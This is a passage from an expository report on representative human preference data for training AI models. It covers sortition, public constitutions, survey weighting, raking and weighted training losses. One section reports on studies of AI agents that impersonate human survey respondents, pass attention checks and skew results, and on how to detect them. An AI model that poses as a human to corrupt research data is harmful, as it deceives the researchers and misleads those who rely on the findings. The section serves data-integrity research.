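| Fay | 42.9% | 50% | 37.5% |
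| Gina | 42.9% | 25% | 37.5% |

The final lottery uses only five of the seven valid pairs. This matters for real pools, which have far too many valid assemblies to list. Flanigan and colleagues show that a relatively small set of assemblies is always enough for the fairest lottery. They use integer linear programming, an optimization method, to find new assemblies to add to the set.

"Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies" compares LEXIMIN with LEGACY, a widely used older method, on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6%. The paper also reports the share of volunteers in each pool whose chance under LEGACY was below the lowest chance under LEXIMIN. The median share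 across the ten pools was 46%.

LEGACY tended to exclude volunteers with several over-represented traits. In a rater pool, these might be young graduates in full-time work, so the young people selected would be unusually likely to lack a degree or a full-time job. The sample would meet its age quota, but its young raters would be unlike most young people. LEXIMIN reduces this problem because it avoids giving any type of volunteer almost no chance of selection when the quotas allow a higher one.

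However, LEXIMIN can only distribute the chances of selection among people who have already volunteered, so the result is still a volunteer sample. It also can't find a panel if the quotas require people the pool doesn't have.

Sana, Wu and Wells ran into both limits in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), when they used LEXIMIN to draw a panel from PRISM's raters for a training experiment. They set quotas for seven traits, including religion, education and employment, and allowed each group's share to differ from its US target by up to a tenth of that target. The largest panel that met these quotas had 145 of the dataset's almost 1,400 raters. They drew from all of PRISM's countries and set no quota for nationality, so the panel matched Americans on the seven traits but included people who don't live in the United States.

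### Asking the public for principles

Some developers have asked people in quota samples to choose the rules a model should follow, rather than to supply training comparisons. In constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, replacing some judgments by human raters. Anthropic normally writes the list itself, but in 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, to get a list from the public.

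Collective Constitutional AI recruited about 1,000 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online system in which people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the organizers used the results to produce a list of 75 principles. Anthropic trained one model on this list and another on its own principles. The two models performed similarly on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias.

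Choosing principles requires much less data than training a reward model, because each principle can apply to many prompts. But each statement received only 34 votes on average, and even a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 17 percentage points on an evenly split question. The project could identify statements with very broad support, but it had little power to rank statements with similar support.

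Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns and can score each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement, rather than simply counting votes. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. If 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement that 75% of each group agrees with has 75% support overall but scores 0.56.

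This scoring makes the result less sensitive to the size of each group, so an imperfect quota distorts the result less than it would distort a simple average. But it doesn't protect people whose views are missing from the sample altogether, because they can't form a group or vote against a statement. It also favours principles that few people dislike over those that settle a disagreement.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to questions involving contested values. It then compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. A worldwide sample of that size can reveal rules that many people dislike, but it is too small to measure disagreement within most countries.

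Sana and colleagues used the 75 principles in the public's 2023 list as a benchmark to judge whether training on a balanced panel brought a model closer to the American public's values. This is a reasonable test of whether two samples of volunteers agree. It is weaker evidence about the whole public, because it would not detect whether both samples left out the same kinds of people, such as those who avoid online studies.

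### Careless, dishonest and AI-written answers

Quota sampling also depends on volunteers being who they say they are. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who studies the integrity of survey data, told Retraction Watch that people have an incentive to take part in surveys even when they don't qualify (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*). Places for groups with few volunteers stay open longest, so false claims do the most harm there.

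Suppose that just 2% of the 9,500 people under 55 in the invented pool of 10,000 claim to be older. These 190 people would join the 500 raters who really are older and make up 28% of the apparent older group. If their preferences resemble those of other younger raters, support for A in the older group would appear to be 41% instead of 35%, and the estimate for all adults would rise by about 2 points.

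Careless answers usually do less harm to a preference comparison, because random choices alone cannot reverse a majority. AI agents that complete surveys on someone's behalf can do more harm. If 48% of people prefer A and a tenth of the raters are agents that always choose A, the estimate rises to 53%. Agents that use the same model are likely to make similar choices, so their errors don't cancel out.

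Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that a language model agent can convincingly imitate a human survey respondent. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks (questions meant to catch people who aren't reading), and its answers were consistent with the age, income and education it gave. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person.

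In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence that many agents are taking surveys mixes up three things: a person using a chatbot to help write an answer, a person giving an agent a single survey to complete, and an agent running its own account on a platform. They say that nobody has shown the third on a platform that tracks members' identities and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

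The best current figures on AI-agent responding come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to participants on seven platforms. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely failed, and counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as a possible AI agent.

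| Source of participants | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---:|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the people tested in person could be due to chance. If the five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, agents would make up about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the sample from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform. These figures may be too high, because people at home can fail by pasting text or looking up answers, which the people tested in person had less opportunity to do. The samples were small, at 76 to 205 participants per platform. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

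The suspect responses changed the survey's results. Participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the suspect responses reduced the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

More sophisticated agents could have passed unnoticed, but Zhang, Walatka and colleagues think this unlikely. Experts who didn't know the tests built six agents, and all six failed. An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests did escape detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Cost will be less of a deterrent if agents become cheaper or if studies pay more, and long rating tasks usually do pay more.

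An earlier study funded by Prolific found fewer problems. Retraction Watch reports that the researchers flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Many of the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than AI chatbots, because the answers were poor and chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. The study used participants with high approval ratings, which would tend to lower the share flagged. Westwood objected that outsiders could not test Prolific's detection tool. Both studies found by far the highest rate on Mechanical Turk.

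Some researchers think people remain a bigger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes work by Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, on Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data. In studies from 2018 to 2023, Litman found that people probably ran these accounts.

People who use AI for part of a task are harder to count. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting text doesn't prove AI use, but some answers included phrases no person would write about themselves.

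### How platforms and researchers respond

Sinha reports that applicants to Prolific go through more than 50 identity and behaviour checks, which 55% of them pass, and that members must periodically confirm their identity with a video selfie. Researchers can also reject unusually fast submissions automatically and use a tool that looks for AI-generated text.

A tool for detecting AI-written responses can have few false alarms and still be wrong about most of the responses it flags if AI use is rare. Prolific's tool flagged none of 124 surveys completed by people, according to Retraction Watch, but a test of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 2.4%. At that rate, if 1% of responses came from AI and the tool caught them all, only about 30% of the flagged responses would be AI-written.

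Rilla and colleagues list steps that researchers can take themselves, such as asking participants not to use AI, blocking pasting, recording typing patterns, and including hidden instructions that an agent would read but a person wouldn't see. None of these is reliable alone. In one study they cite, up to 24% of participants used AI after being asked not to. Spoken answers and supervised video sessions are harder to fake, but they cost more and raise privacy concerns.

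Several of these methods don't suit preference comparisons. The most effective single test in the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues measured how people typed, but a rater who only clicks on the better of two answers types nothing. A developer could get typing to check by asking raters to write their own prompts or explain some of their choices, though this would not catch someone who asks a chatbot which answer to pick and then explains the choice in their own words.

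Stricter checks also change who is in the pool. Sinha doesn't report pass rates by age, so it is unclear whether older applicants are more likely to fail a video selfie or a test of normal online behaviour. If they are, the checks would remove some impostors from the older group but also leave fewer genuine older raters to fill its quota, and these would be the ones most at ease with the technology.

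## Weighting and post-stratification

When a rater pool has too few older people to fill a quota, a developer can instead keep everyone and count the older raters' answers more heavily. Post-stratification does this by dividing the sample into cells, which are groups defined by one or more traits, and giving everyone in cell $g$ the weight

$$a_g = \frac{W_g}{w_g}$$

As before, $W_g$ is the cell's share of the population and $w_g$ is its share of the sample. The table applies this to 1,000 raters from the invented pool in which young people are over-represented.

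| Age group | Raters | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted number who prefer A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18–34 | 700 | 0.43 | 300 | 180 |
| 35–54 | 250 | 1.32 | 330 | 165 |
| 55 and over | 50 | 7.40 | 370 | 129.5 |

The weighted estimate is 474.5 out of 1,000, or 47%, which matches the true figure. The unweighted estimate was 56%. An older rater now counts about 17 times as much as a young one, which offsets young adults being 17 times as likely to join the pool.

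In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose the same formula for people who label text. They note that population shares come from official statistics or surveys, but that developers may have to ask raters about themselves to get the sample shares.

Probability samples need a similar adjustment for people who refuse to join or later leave. Pew Research Center (2026), for example, adjusts its panel's starting weights to match population figures. A volunteer pool has no starting weights, so the adjustment alone has to make the sample match the population.

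### The cost in precision

After weighting, 50 people supply 37% of the estimate. If five of them had chosen differently, the result would move by 3.7 points.

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect in 1965 to measure losses of this kind. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give Kish's formula for unequal weights:

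$$\text{design effect} = \frac{n\sum_i a_i^2}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2} = 1 + cv^2$$

Here $a_i$ is person $i$'s weight, and $cv$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,302, so the design effect is 3.3. The older raters account for 83% of the sum of squares.

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is about 300 for the 1,000 raters. The margin of error therefore grows from 3.1 to 5.6 points. The weighted estimate has a range of 42% to 53%, so the developer can't tell whether most people prefer A or B. The unweighted range of 53% to 59% is entirely above 50%, but it excludes the true figure. The developer would need about 3,300 raters from the same pool to get a weighted estimate with a margin of 3.1 points.

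Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. Kalton and colleagues give an extreme case in which it fails. If researchers weight a sample to the known number of women and then estimate the proportion of women, the estimate has no sampling error, whatever the formula implies. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* also warns that the formula does not account for which question the researchers are asking. In the age example the difference is small, since adding up the error from each age group directly gives a margin of 5.4 points.

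A second design effect arises when each rater makes several comparisons, because one person's choices tend to be similar. For $b$ comparisons per rater, it is $1+(b-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. The spread of preferences assumed earlier for panel surveys implies a correlation of about 0.16, so the design effect for ten comparisons per rater is 2.4. Combined with the effect of the age weights, it becomes 8.0. Ten comparisons from each of 1,000 raters would then estimate an average across many prompts about as precisely as one comparison from each of 1,250 randomly chosen people.

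Weighting can also make an estimate less accurate. If the three age groups preferred A at rates of 50%, 48% and 45%, the unweighted estimate from 1,000 raters would have a bias of 1.8 points and a typical total error of 2.4 points. Weighting would remove the bias but raise the total error to 2.9 points. It would improve accuracy only with more than about 1,800 raters.

### Trimming large weights

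Researchers often compromise by trimming, which means capping the largest weights and spreading the excess over everyone else. This lowers the variance but brings back some of the bias. The table shows the effect of capping the older raters' weight in the original example.

| Largest weight | Average estimate | Total error with 1,000 raters (points) | Total error with 200 raters (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
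| 7.4 (no trimming) | 47% | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 50% | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 52% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 1 (no weighting) | 56% | 8.9 | 9.5 |

With 1,000 raters, both caps make the estimate less accurate. With 200 raters, only ten of whom are 55 or over, a cap of 5 helps because the random error is so large.

A developer can't calculate these totals without knowing the true preferences, so statisticians use rules based on the weights alone. One common rule sets the cap at the median weight plus four or five times the interquartile range, the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the weights. In the example, the cap would be about 4.0 or 4.9.

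Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, tested four trimming rules on 1,000 samples of US census tracts. Trimming reduced the mean squared error for the three variables that had little correlation with the weights, but could increase it for the two that had a stronger correlation. This matters for preference data because weighting is most useful when the heavily weighted raters have different preferences from the rest, and trimming then removes part of the correction.

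### Raking

Post-stratification on several traits needs the population share of every combination of groups, while raking needs only the share of each group on each trait. Raking adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the population on one trait, then the next, and repeats this until the sample matches on all of them.

Suppose 60% of a population is under 55 and 35% has a degree. A developer has 1,000 raters, of whom 800 are under 55 and 650 have a degree.

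1. The developer multiplies the weights of everyone under 55 by 600/800 and of everyone else by 400/200. The ages now match, but 675 of the weighted raters have a degree.
2. The developer multiplies the graduates' weights by 350/675 and the other raters' weights by 650/325. Education now matches, but the number under 55 has risen to 644.
3. Adjusting for age again brings the number of graduates to 356, which is already close to the target of 350.
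4. After a few more rounds, both traits match.

| Step | Under 55, degree | Under 55, no degree | 55 and over, degree | 55 and over, no degree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raters | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| After step 1 | 375 | 225 | 300 | 100 |
| After step 2 | 194 | 450 | 156 | 200 |
| After step 3 | 181 | 419 | 175 | 225 |
| Final | 178 | 422 | 172 | 228 |
| Population | 230 | 370 | 120 | 280 |

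The last row shows an invented population. The raked sample matches its totals for age and education but still includes too many older graduates, 172 instead of 120. In this pool, older raters are more likely than younger ones to have a degree, whereas in the population they are less likely to. Each raking step multiplies the weights of everyone in an age group or education group by the same number, so raking can't reverse that pattern.

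Getting the combinations wrong doesn't bias the estimate if the effects of the two traits add up, as when having a degree raises support for A by 10 points at every age. It can bias the estimate when the effect of one trait depends on the other. Suppose 55% of people prefer A in every group except older people without a degree, where only 25% do. Overall support for A is then 46.6%, but the raked estimate is 48.2%.

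Raking makes sense when the population shares come from separate sources, such as age from a census and religion from a survey, or when many cells would be empty or too small to weight. The five traits considered earlier form 800 cells when combined, but raking only has to match the population shares of their 20 categories. Researchers can also rake on pairs of traits, such as age by education, which would fix the error in this example.

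*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* presents HUMAINE, in which Prolific participants compared 28 chatbots. It estimates how much each age, ethnic and political group raises or lowers a model's score, then averages these effects using each group's share of the population. Much like raking, this method assumes that the effects for one person add together, so the ranking could be wrong if, for instance, being older affected Democrats' preferences differently from Republicans'.

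### The assumption within each cell

Post-stratification corrects the mix of cells, but it assumes that within each cell, people who take part have the same preferences, on average, as people who stay away. Quotas rely on the same assumption, and more raters or a better weighting formula can't remove it.

Weighting by age does not correct for differences between a platform's older raters and older people in general. Suppose that 40% of people aged 55 and over are at ease with technology, and that half of them prefer A, compared with a quarter of the rest. Then 35% of older people prefer A. If 90% of the platform's older raters are at ease with technology, 47.5% of its older raters prefer A.

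Weighting by age now gives 52% support for A. The error falls from 9.4 points to 4.6, but a majority still appears to prefer A.

If the developer had asked raters about their ease with technology, and knew the population figure, it could split the older group into two cells:

| Older raters | Number in a sample of 1,000 | Weight | Prefer A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At ease with technology | 45 | 3.3 | 50% |
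| Not at ease | 5 | 44.4 | 25% |

This brings the estimate back to 47%. But five raters now represent 22% of all adults, and Kish's design effect is 10.9. The 1,000 raters therefore give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 90, with a margin of error of 10 points. If the platform had no older raters who were uncomfortable with technology, weighting couldn't represent them.

Weighting assumes that the people in each group who respond resemble those who don't, and election polls show that this assumption can fail even after careful adjustment. Pew Research Center has weighted its panel by party affiliation since 2014, but its *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that Pew's polls and others still underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2024. Matching the shares of Republicans and Democrats does not correct this error if the people in each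 party who answer polls are less likely to support Trump than those who don't.

In June 2025, Pew also began weighting on past votes. The change moved 182 of 184 estimates by only 1 point or less, partly because the party weights had already made much of the correction. Pew could weight this way because election results supply the true totals, but AI developers lack comparable totals.

A high response rate does not guarantee that the assumption holds either. Verasight cites a 2026 study which found that Trump supporters were less likely to respond to the 2020 American National Election Study, even though its response rate was 36.7%.

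### How much weighting repairs volunteer samples

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested weighting methods on more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels. They compared the results with 24 figures from high-quality US surveys on subjects such as voting, finances and technology use. To see whether sample size mattered, they repeatedly drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 from these interviews.

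The researchers tried raking, matching and propensity weighting, alone and in combination. Matching works much like YouGov's sample matching. Propensity weighting compares the volunteers with a population dataset to estimate how over-represented each set of traits is, then gives less weight to people whose traits are more over-represented. If age were the only trait, propensity weighting would give the same weights as post-stratification.

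They applied each method with two sets of variables. The first contained age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region. The second added party, ideology, voter registration and whether someone was an evangelical Christian.

| Adjustment | Average bias (points) |
|---|---:|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and politics | 6.3 |
| Best result from any method | 6.0 |

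The best method removed only about 30% of the bias. Adding the political variables reduced the bias by 1.4 points on average, while replacing raking with a more complex technique never reduced it by more than 0.3 points. Raking worked equally well with 2,000 people and 8,000, because the extra volunteers differed from the public in the same ways as the others.

The gain from demographics was small, but the three panels had already filled demographic quotas, so the weights had little left to correct. A pool as skewed as the invented one could gain much more. The result also shows that a sample can have roughly the right mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups and still be wrong by 8 points on average.

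The political variables helped most with questions about political engagement, where the average bias started at 22.3 points. The most elaborate combination of techniques reduced it to 19.4 points with demographics alone and to 10.6 with the political variables added. Estimates of 2014 turnout were still 17 points too high, although some of that error may have come from people who said they had voted when they hadn't.

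Weighting made the financial estimates worse. The volunteers were poorer than the public but better educated. Correcting for education gave more weight to people with less schooling, who tended to have lower incomes, so the weighted sample was even poorer. Crowdwork pools could have the same problem. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite research showing that Mechanical Turk workers have lower incomes than the US population, and the US raters in Community Alignment are unusually well educated. A developer that corrected only for education might give even more influence to people on low incomes, which would matter if they wanted different financial advice from a chatbot than other people do.

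The effect on opinions also depended on the subject. Adding the political variables lowered support for the Affordable Care Act from 51% to 46%, but left the share who thought the economic system unfairly favoured powerful interests at 72%. Weighting on political variables seems more likely to change results for preferences about politically charged answers than for preferences about writing style.

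Other studies also found that weighting removed only part of the error in online samples. Google (2019) found that weighting reduced the errors in its own online survey product by 10%, compared with 24% for Pew's samples. In *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023), the Harris Poll found that an opt-in sample still differed from a Pew reference survey on volunteering and party affiliation after demographic weighting. Both companies sold surveys, so neither had an obvious reason to understate the benefits of weighting.

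The 2023 comparison by Mercer and Lau suggests that the problem has persisted. After weighting, the opt-in samples still overestimated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 percentage points. The study used different questions from the 2018 one, so comparing the two doesn't show whether opt-in samples have improved.

Weighting also can't correct careless or dishonest answers, and it may amplify them. In the opt-in samples, 19% of Hispanic adults and 15% of adults under 30 answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 8% of all adults. In the probability panels, the figure was 1–2% for each group. If an opt-in sample has too few Hispanic adults, weighting makes their answers count for more, including the doubtful ones.

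### Choosing variables for preference data

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that weighting raters can remove selection bias only if developers record the traits that affect both who takes part and how they judge. Developers also need trustworthy population figures for these traits, and raters need to report their own traits truthfully. Some crowdworkers give false demographic details to protect their privacy.

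Age meets these conditions best. In HUMAINE, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Each group made a similar number of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain why age stood out. The census also provides excellent figures for age.

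Education is also easy to weight on in the United States, because the Census Bureau's American Community Survey measures it every year. Weighting on it matters because raters' education levels often differ greatly from the population's, as those of the vaccine survey respondents did. HUMAINE adjusted for neither education nor gender, so its results can't show how much they affect the ranking.

Politics probably matters for some prompts and not others. Mercer and colleagues note that no US government survey measures party, ideology or religion, yet the HUMAINE paper describes all its population shares, including those for political groups, as census data. Researchers can use party affiliation estimates from Pew's annual National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS), but Pew rakes that survey to population benchmarks too, so these estimates are themselves weighted (Pew Research Center, *2025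 NPORS Methodology Statement*, 2025).

Researchers can combine surveys when no single one measures every trait they need. For the 2018 study, Mercer and colleagues merged nine surveys and used a statistical model to fill in the answers each one lacked. They then kept 20,000 records from the American Community Survey, which now included modelled traits such as party and voter registration. Within demographic groups, the modelled traits differed from the original surveys by an average of 2 percentage points. A developer could use such a dataset to weight on combinations of traits, as long as it treated the modelled ones as estimates.

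No official statistic measures comfort with technology, but US government surveys have asked about tablets, texting and social networking, and a developer could ask its raters the same questions. In the 2018 study, estimates of tablet ownership from the opt-in samples were off by 20 points before weighting, and weighting on demographics alone corrected little of the bias on technology questions. If comfort with technology affects how people want a chatbot to behave, leaving it out of the weighting could cause a substantial error.

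Experience with AI may be the most relevant trait, since it plausibly affects both whether someone signs up to rate chatbots and what they like. If the target population is current users, the developer can exclude everyone else and weight by how often people use AI. If the target is all adults, the developer needs a recent probability survey that asked about AI use in the same words as its own questionnaire, because "Have you ever used a chatbot?" and "Do you use AI every week?" would give very different shares.

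The figure for AI use also needs to be recent because use changes quickly. Suppose 65% of regular users prefer answer A, compared with 40% of other people. If 30% of adults were regular users when the reference survey took place, weighting to that share gives 47.5% support for A. If the share has since grown to 45%, true support is 51.3%, so the outdated target would make B appear to be the majority's choice. Mercer and colleagues similarly warn that old targets for party affiliation can hide real changes in opinion. Age and education change slowly enough that a census figure from last year is nearly as good as a new one, but a developer weighting on AI use would need to update its target much more often.

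## Using survey weights when training a model

Developers can apply survey weights to a training loss by multiplying each comparison's loss by the weight of the rater who made it. In the invented pool, an older rater's loss would be multiplied by 7.4 and a young rater's by 0.43. If every rater compared the same two answers once, weighting would change the fitted Bradley–Terry gap from 0.25 in A's favour to 0.10 in B's favour, the same as in the population.

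Clémençon, Bertail and Papa (2019), in *Learning from Survey Training Samples*, worked out the theory for classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories. They divide each training example's loss by its inclusion probability, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does with survey answers. For any given classifier, the result equals the loss over the whole population on average. They also prove a limit on how much worse the trained classifier can be than the best one available. The main term of this limit grows in proportion to

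$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa \log N}{n}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n/N}{\min_i \pi_i}$$

where $n$ is the sample size, $N$ is the population size and $\kappa$ is the average inclusion probability divided by the smallest one. In the age example $\kappa$ is 7.4, the same as the largest weight. The guarantee for 1,000 weighted raters is therefore only about as strong as for 135 equally weighted ones.

The proof assumes that the inclusion probabilities are known and that the classifier comes from a family of limited complexity. Developers don't know the probabilities for a volunteer pool, and large neural networks are flexible enough to cause a separate problem, described below.

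### Counting people instead of comparisons

Raters usually make different numbers of comparisons, so the developer also has to decide how much each person should count. Let $a_i$ be rater $i$'s survey weight, $k_i$ the number of comparisons they made, and $\ell_j$ the loss on comparison $j$. The weighted loss is then

$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i a_i}\sum_i a_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j \in C_i} \ell_j\right)$$

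where $C_i$ is the set of comparisons that rater $i$ made. The part in brackets is the rater's average loss. Dividing by $k_i$ gives two people with the same survey weight the same influence, however many comparisons each of them made.

Without this step, prolific raters can cancel out the survey weights. Suppose the young raters in the invented pool make 100 comparisons each, the middle group 40 and the oldest group 20. The table shows each group's share of the total weight and the preference a model would learn.

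| Loss | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | Support for A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unweighted | 86% | 12% | 1% | 58% |
| Age weights only | 59% | 26% | 15% | 54% |
| Age weights, divided by $k_i$ | 30% | 33% | 37% | 47% |

With the age weights alone, the model would still learn that most people prefer A. Calculating the weights from each group's share of comparisons would correct the group totals, but a few people who made many comparisons could still dominate their group.

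Dividing by $k_i$ makes the estimate less precise, because someone who made one comparison counts as much as someone who made 99. In a pool with 100 raters of each kind and the correlation of 0.16 assumed earlier, the standard error rises by about a third. Dividing by $k_i$ changes the estimate itself very little when prolific and occasional raters have similar preferences. In one analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), giving each annotator equal weight, instead of each pair, changed the average in each category by less than one point.

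### When raters write their own prompts

Weighting raters also changes which prompts count most. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus a penalty for each prompt and pair of answers. The penalty measures the gap between the model's predicted preference and the preference in the data, weighted by how often that comparison appears. If the model can't match every preference, it will most closely match those for the comparisons that appear most often.

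PRISM's older participants, for example, talked about elections more than its younger ones. Suppose elections are the subject of 10% of the young raters' prompts, 20% of the middle group's and 40% of the oldest group's. If everyone writes the same number of prompts, elections account for 14% of the unweighted loss and 24% of the age-weighted loss. That increase is correct if the developer wants to represent the conversations the whole population would have, but it is a mistake if the developer wants the population's views on a fixed set of prompts.

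The weights don't produce the right mix of people on each subject either. If $s_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$'s comparisons that concern subject $x$, and $p_g(x)$ is that group's support for answer A, the model learns

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_g W_g\, s_g(x)\, p_g(x)}{\sum_g W_g\, s_g(x)}$$

In the example, people aged 55 and over supply 61% of the weight on election prompts, although they are 37% of adults. If each age group supports A at the same rate as before, the model learns that 42% of people, instead of 47%, prefer A on this subject.

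Assigning prompts at random solves this because every group then has the same $s_g(x)$. Developers can also calculate separate weights for each subject if they have enough raters from every group on every subject. When only one person has judged a prompt, a weight can change how much that person's choice affects the model's predictions for similar prompts, but it can't show what others would have preferred.

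### Copying labels from under-represented raters

PAIR, the method that Eckman and colleagues developed for labelled text, repeats labels in the training data according to their weights instead of weighting the loss. The developer calculates each rater's post-stratification weight, multiplies all the weights by a constant and rounds them to whole numbers. A label with a rounded weight of 3 appears three times.

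Scaling the weights by a constant before rounding can keep people from being removed. The age weights of 0.43, 1.32 and 7.4 would otherwise round to 0, 1 and 7, which would delete every young rater. Dividing them all by 0.43 before rounding gives 1, 3 and 17 copies. The enlarged dataset is then 30% young, 33% middle-aged and 37% older, almost exactly the population mix.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets that people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. They imagined a population with equal numbers of two types of people. Type A people were less likely than the original raters to call a tweet offensive, and type B people were more likely to, by the same amount. The researchers varied this amount from 5 to 30 percentage points and created four datasets:

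| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each dataset and measured its calibration error, the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of the original raters who called it offensive. With either unbalanced dataset, the error grew as the two types diverged. With PAIR, it stayed close to that of the model trained on representative data.

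The models' F1 scores, a common measure of classification accuracy, hardly differed. F1 depends only on the final yes-or-no decision, so lowering a predicted probability from 80% to 70% doesn't affect it. Similarly, a skewed rater pool could distort the gaps between a reward model's scores without changing its accuracy much. Developers often check how accurately a reward model predicts which answer people chose, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of those gaps.

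The results for hate speech, which made up only 17% of labels, were unclear. PAIR did not improve calibration or accuracy, and at some sizes of the difference between the two rater types, the models trained on unbalanced data had lower calibration errors than the model trained on representative data. The design of the simulation probably contributed to this. Suppose 5% of the original raters called a tweet hateful and the difference is 20 points. Type A's probability can't fall below zero, while type B's rises to 25%, so a balanced group averages 12.5%. A group with three type A raters for every type B rater averages about 6%, which happens to be closer to the original 5%.

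Eckman and colleagues then looked only at tweets that 40–60% of the original raters had flagged, where probabilities could not reach zero. PAIR and representative data gave similar results for hate speech on these tweets, and both did better than the unbalanced data.

The simulation shows that correct weights can still work after training. It doesn't test whether the weights would be correct in practice, because the researchers unbalanced the data by removing type B labels at random, and the labels of real volunteers aren't a random selection.

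### Training on a balanced panel

Sana and colleagues tried two ways of balancing real preference data from PRISM. As described earlier, they used the selection algorithm LEXIMIN to create a lottery over panels of 145 raters that roughly matched US adults on seven traits. The first method, Hard Panel, draws one panel $S$ and trains only on its members' comparisons. If $L_i$ is rater $i$'s average loss, the training loss is

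$$L_{\text{hard}}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} L_i$$

The second method, Soft Panel, keeps everyone and weights each rater by $\pi_i$, their chance of selection in the lottery:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

The weight here is $\pi_i$ rather than the Horvitz–Thompson weight $1/\pi_i$, which corrects for a selection that has already happened. This lottery describes the balanced panels that the researchers want, so people from groups that are scarce in PRISM have a high chance of selection and therefore a large weight.

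Averaged over the lottery, $L_{\text{hard}}(S)$ equals the Soft Panel loss. The lottery selects rater $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, so $L_i$ has an average weight of $\pi_i/|S|$. These weights add up to 1 because the selection probabilities add up to the panel size. The equality is between average losses, so a model trained on one panel can still differ from the Soft Panel model.

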